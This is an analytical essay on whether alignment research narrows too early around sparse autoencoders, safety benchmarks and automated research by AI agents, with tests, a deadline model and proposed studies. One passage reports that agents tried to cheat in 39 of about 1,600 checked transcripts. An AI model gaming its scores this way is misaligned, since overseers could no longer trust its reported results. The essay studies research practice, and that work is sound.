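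Problems with a clear score are to alignment what topics with plentiful data are to the natural sciences. Researchers who give such problems to AI agents may benefit greatly in their own careers, as natural scientists who used AI seem to have done. But most of the papers in these studies used older kinds of machine learning to analyse data, not agents that can run a whole experiment. The studies also don't test the hope that AI will free people to work on problems without a score. Natural scientists who used AI seem to have published more papers, but nobody has measured how many of them used the time they saved to take on a harder question.

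## Observations that would separate productive focus from premature narrowing

A narrowing is premature if it goes further than the evidence supports and is hard to reverse. Six observations would help show whether a narrowing meets these two conditions.

| Test | Expected if the focus is productive | Expected if the narrowing is premature | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement: did a success that rivals recognised come before the convergence? | Supporters of other approaches agree that the method solved something they cared about | People join because of free code, famous advocates or one another | Early successes are always incomplete, and hindsight colours them |
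| Carry-over: do gains on the tool's own metric carry over to tasks defined without the tool? | Outside tasks improve too | Only the tool's own metric improves | The outside task may suit the method badly, or a baseline may already solve it |
| Anomalies: do people heed bad results whoever reports them? | The response depends on how strong the result is | Outsiders' results change little until insiders repeat them | Insiders may report later, when more evidence exists |
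| Exit: how fast, and at what cost, does effort move when the evidence turns? | People move within months and reuse their skills | People stay, or know how to do nothing else | People may leave because of fashion |
| Alternatives: do other approaches keep people and money? | A few capable groups carry on | Nobody is left who could restart the work | Some alternatives deserve to die |
| Neglected problems: do they prove tractable when someone tries? | Serious attempts get nowhere | Modest attempts succeed quickly | People try the easiest neglected problems first |

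Achievement, carry-over and anomalies concern the evidence for the favoured method. Exit, alternatives and neglected problems concern the cost of having been wrong.

No single observation is decisive. Researchers who leave a method within months may be responding to evidence, or they may be following a respected team, as some apparently did when they gave up on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). To tell which, one would check whether they moved to methods with better results or just to newer ones.

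### Scoring three cases

SAEs and safety benchmarks have track records long enough to judge, but automated alignment research, in which AI agents propose ideas, run experiments and revise their methods with little human help, is newer. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two researchers reached 0.23 after a week of tuning known methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days. In a later study, Anthropic had agents work on ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that already have public benchmarks, and the agents made progress on all ten.

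| Test | SAEs | Safety benchmarks | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Partly: readable features, but no practical success | Record too thin: little evidence on why people adopted the popular ones | Partly: large gains, but only on problems with a score |
| Carry-over | Mostly no, except for finding the unexpected | Mixed: many scores follow capability | Mostly yes on withheld tests, no in one production trial |
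| Anomalies | Partly, and late | Partly: critics publish flaws, but companies keep reporting some of the same scores | Record too thin: the developers found most of the known flaws |
| Exit | Fast | Record too thin outside a few companies | Too early |
| Alternatives | Yes | Partly: few tests look for unanticipated risks | Too early, though agents tend to crowd together |
| Neglected problems | Partly: simple probes did better than expected | Record too thin: some easy tests remain unbuilt | Partly: some unpromising ideas worked |

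Carry-over has the best evidence. *Steering LLMs?* reports that SAEs fall short of prompting on AxBench even with better labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits SAEBench, which scores SAEs with six proxies. The paper defines an SAE's quality as how well its directions align with meaningful concepts. An SAE could have high quality by this definition and still not help catch a harmful request, so even perfectly reliable metrics would leave the question of carry-over open.

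SAEBench also provides slight evidence about how researchers respond to anomalies. Its developers later added a test based on a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues that had mostly favoured ordinary probes over SAEs. So people who build SAE tools did respond to an unwelcome result, although some of the researchers who produced it were insiders.

Automated research has produced methods that carry over to new settings, but the evidence has limits. Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' best ideas for judging chat responses and applied them to mathematics and coding. One worked on both, and the other failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the ideas on a production model, it improved the result by half a point, which could easily be noise. Methods carried over better in the later study, where the best ones also worked on benchmarks the agents hadn't seen, in Petri's simulated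 conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all these tests cover failures that somebody had already thought to measure, and Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

The same study compared the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents scored higher, but the researchers couldn't test and revise their proposals, so the comparison is weak support for the claim that rivals would recognise the achievement.

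Anthropic also checked about 1,600 of the agents' transcripts for cheating and found attempts in 39. Publishing this counts in the developers' favour, but it doesn't show how they would respond to an outsider who reported something worse.

There is least evidence about neglected problems, because the test requires somebody to work on them. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. In one, the agents scored 0.75 after keeping only the half of the training examples whose labels were most consistent with which examples the strong model treated as similar. Experts can evidently misjudge which ideas will work. But an agent could try each of these ideas and get a score, which isn't possible for the problems critics most often describe as neglected.

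Figures for how much funding each approach receives also seem to be missing, though Arb Research's rough headcounts give some idea of how many people work on each. Funding matters because a method with ten researchers on long grants is much less likely to be abandoned than one with ten fellows whose funding ends in three months.

### The deadline

Astronomers took generations to replace Ptolemy's system, and little depended on how soon they did it. Alignment researchers may have much less time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI.

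Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The two dates refer to different events, so comparing them somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project both estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly speeding up its own development) that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

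Erdil and Lifland and colleagues differ mainly on whether AI systems could keep finding much better ways to use a fixed supply of computing power and data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to be confident. Lifland and colleagues rely most on an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. From this they calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave that speed-up less than a 4% chance by November 2026. Their forecast could change this much again, so it would be unwise to plan a whole field around one date.

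A short deadline is a reason not to narrow, because researchers have less time to correct a mistake, but also a reason to narrow, because slow alternatives won't produce results in time. A simple calculation shows when each consideration matters.

Suppose a field puts everyone on one method, which later fails. Let C be the number of years researchers need to notice the failure and move. Let L be the number of years of work an alternative needs before it pays off, and T the number of years left. After the failure, the alternative pays off in year C + L. If a few people had worked on it from the start, it would have paid off in year L. The early convergence therefore costs the field this alternative when

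L ≤ T < C + L.

If T is less than L, nobody could have finished the alternative anyway. If T is at least C + L, the field can correct its mistake and still finish the alternative.

The SAE episode suggests that C is about two years, counting from the first striking papers to the retreat. If the deadline is 13 years away, as in Erdil's median estimate, convergence makes the field lose only the alternatives that need between 11 and 13 years. If the deadline is one year away, the field has no time to correct course and loses every alternative that could still have succeeded in time, though these are all projects that take a year or less.

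People who expect the deadline in 2027 have little reason to protect a ten-year theoretical programme in the hope that it will finish in time. They do have a strong reason to protect neglected work that takes months, such as comparing popular methods with simple baselines or testing whether agents lose their instructions when they summarise old messages. People who share Erdil's median can expect the field to recover from most mistakes, and should worry more about the slowest work.

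The calculation leaves out several things. C probably grows the longer a convergence lasts, because the people who knew the alternatives retire and nobody replaces them. Faster AI research would shorten both C and L. The deadline may also be less final than in the formula, since capable AI might do some of the neglected work. Nobody knows T, either. Erdil's own 20% is high enough to justify some quick neglected work, and someone who thinks 2027 is likely but not certain can still justify a little slow work.

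T also depends on what people do. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they succeeded, slow alternatives would become more valuable, and a field that had dropped them for lack of time would be badly placed to use the extra time.

Short horizons can also cause narrowing. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise, even with its new horizon of at most 18 months. But if many teams adopt a similar horizon at once, hardly anyone will do the slow work that would matter if Erdil is right.

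### Before and after a tool arrives

To find out whether tools steer research, one could compare what people studied before and after a library added support for a particular model. Suppose the number of papers on that model rises from 4 in the six months before to 12 in the six months after. Over the same period, papers on similar models without support rise from 4 to 7 because the field is growing. Subtracting this increase of three from the increase of eight gives an estimated library effect of five papers.

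The comparison fails if the maintainers added the model because interest in it was already rising. Researchers could check for this by looking at the trend before the release. They could also focus on models whose support arrived late for engineering reasons unrelated to demand.

The number of papers on a model can grow without the field's range of questions narrowing. To tell whether it has narrowed, someone would have to classify each paper's question and follow individual researchers over time. If most of the new papers came from people who had never published in the field before, the model added to the field's research. If most came from people who had stopped studying how training produces harmful behaviour, the model drew effort away from that problem.

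The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, would make a good case to study. It is an improved version of a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The developers released their code, ready-made lenses and an interactive demonstration on Neuronpedia. Anthropic had recently published a paper on the original technique, which probably increased interest by itself, but the paper publicised the technique for every model, while the ready-made lenses saved work only on some. A larger rise in papers on those models would suggest that convenience mattered. The J++ lens can replace the older one without other changes, so the study should count existing users separately from people who took up the technique after the release.

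### Assigning tools and topics at random

Wen and colleagues have already run a similar experiment with AI agents. They gave each of nine agents a different research direction and let another nine choose their own. A Claude model sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods. The agents that chose for themselves soon settled on a few families, such as having the model train on its own outputs. The agents with assigned directions continued to explore a wider range of families, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

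This is fairly direct evidence that assigning directions can help a research team, but there was only one team in each condition. The agents were also copies of one model, so their ideas were probably more similar than people's would be. Repeating the experiment would help rule out chance, but it wouldn't make the agents' ideas less similar. The successful run cost about $18,000, so ten teams in each condition would cost about $360,000.

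A fellowship could run a similar experiment with people. Before fellows chose their research questions, a random half would get a ready-made toolkit for one popular method and a week of help using it. The others would get a week of help with general-purpose code. At the end of the programme and again a year later, raters would classify all the fellows' questions and methods without knowing who had received the toolkit. If the toolkit changed the fellows' methods but not their questions, critics would have less reason to worry about it.

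The experiment would need many fellows. With 120 people, about the size of a MATS cohort, it could reliably detect only differences of about 26 percentage points or more in the share choosing a given kind of question. Three cohorts would lower that threshold to about 15 points. Fellows also share offices and code, so some of those without the toolkit would probably borrow it, and the effect would look smaller than it is. Assigning the toolkit by mentor group would reduce borrowing, but fellows with the same mentor tend to choose similar projects, so the experiment would need more people.

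A mentor could also offer one standard project and one on a neglected problem, and assign them by lot among fellows willing to do either. This would show whether the neglected problem is tractable for ordinary fellows, not just for the unusual people who volunteer for it. A failure would be much less informative than a success, though, because three months is short.

### Coding papers to a plan fixed in advance

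Researchers who classify papers after seeing the results can usually find some measure that supports their view. For example, two readily available measures of how concentrated AI research is give different impressions. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) uses one of them, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every topic gets equal attention and approaches 1 when one topic gets almost all of it. By this measure, inequality between AI topics fell until about 2012 and then rose, perhaps because of deep learning.

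*Paper Espresso* (2026) measures variety using entropy, which is higher when papers are spread more evenly over more topics. From May 2023 to March 2026, entropy stayed around 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally common topics, with no lasting trend toward narrower research. Yet five broad topics covered more than 56% of the papers, so whether the collection looks varied or concentrated depends on how finely it is divided. The two studies cover different periods and may both be right. Neither measures alignment research separately, and anyone who does should choose the measure and the categories before looking at the data.

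Silva stated in advance which results would contradict each expectation. For example, Silva expected safety research to rely on evidence measured on models. That expectation would have been wrong if safety papers had used evidence from participants, deployments or audits about as often as ethics papers did. A study of narrowing could do the same. If a method's popularity rests on evidence, a growing share of the papers using it should test it on tasks defined without it as the method spreads.

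A more detailed protocol appears in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University. Navaie registered a plan to draw at least 30 alignment papers at random from four areas and have two people code each one. They would record whether a paper does each of five things, such as reporting worst-case results or citing independent verification of its main claim. So far Navaie has coded ten papers alone:

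| Marker | Papers that met it |
|---|---|
| Discusses remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 of 10 |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 |
| Meets the standard for openness | 1 of 10 |
| Reports results completely | 1 of 10 |
| Cites independent verification of its main claim | 0 of 10 |

Navaie concludes from the last row that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research. But most papers come out before anyone has had a chance to replicate them, so a paper can rarely cite a replication of its own main claim. It would be better to follow each claim for a few years and count later attempts to check it. This would also help with the question about anomalies, by showing whether later papers cite the failed checks and whether that depends on who ran them.

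A separate audit of eight influential papers shows why it helps to publish the individual codings. Navaie describes the scores for independent verification as near zero in every area, but in the accompanying table, three of the four areas average between 0.75 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. Navaie plans to release the coding sheets for a larger study, which would let readers resolve such discrepancies.

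The protocol is designed to measure how well researchers report their work, and it doesn't record what they chose to study. A field could do well on all five markers even if everyone in it worked on the same problem. To study narrowing, coders would also have to record each paper's question, method, software and model, whether it includes a simple baseline, and whether it tests the method on an outside task. They would often need the full text, since abstracts tend to leave out the software.

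Thirty papers would also be too few. If half of them had some feature, the true share could plausibly be from a third to two-thirds. To detect a rise from 30% to 50% between two periods, the coders would need about 93 papers from each period.

A small team could do this in a few months. The fellowship experiment would take about two years, including three cohorts and the follow-up, so it would produce results after the date Lifland and colleagues expect. Anyone who takes that date seriously should start with the coding study and the repeated trials with AI agents, which took Wen and colleagues five days.
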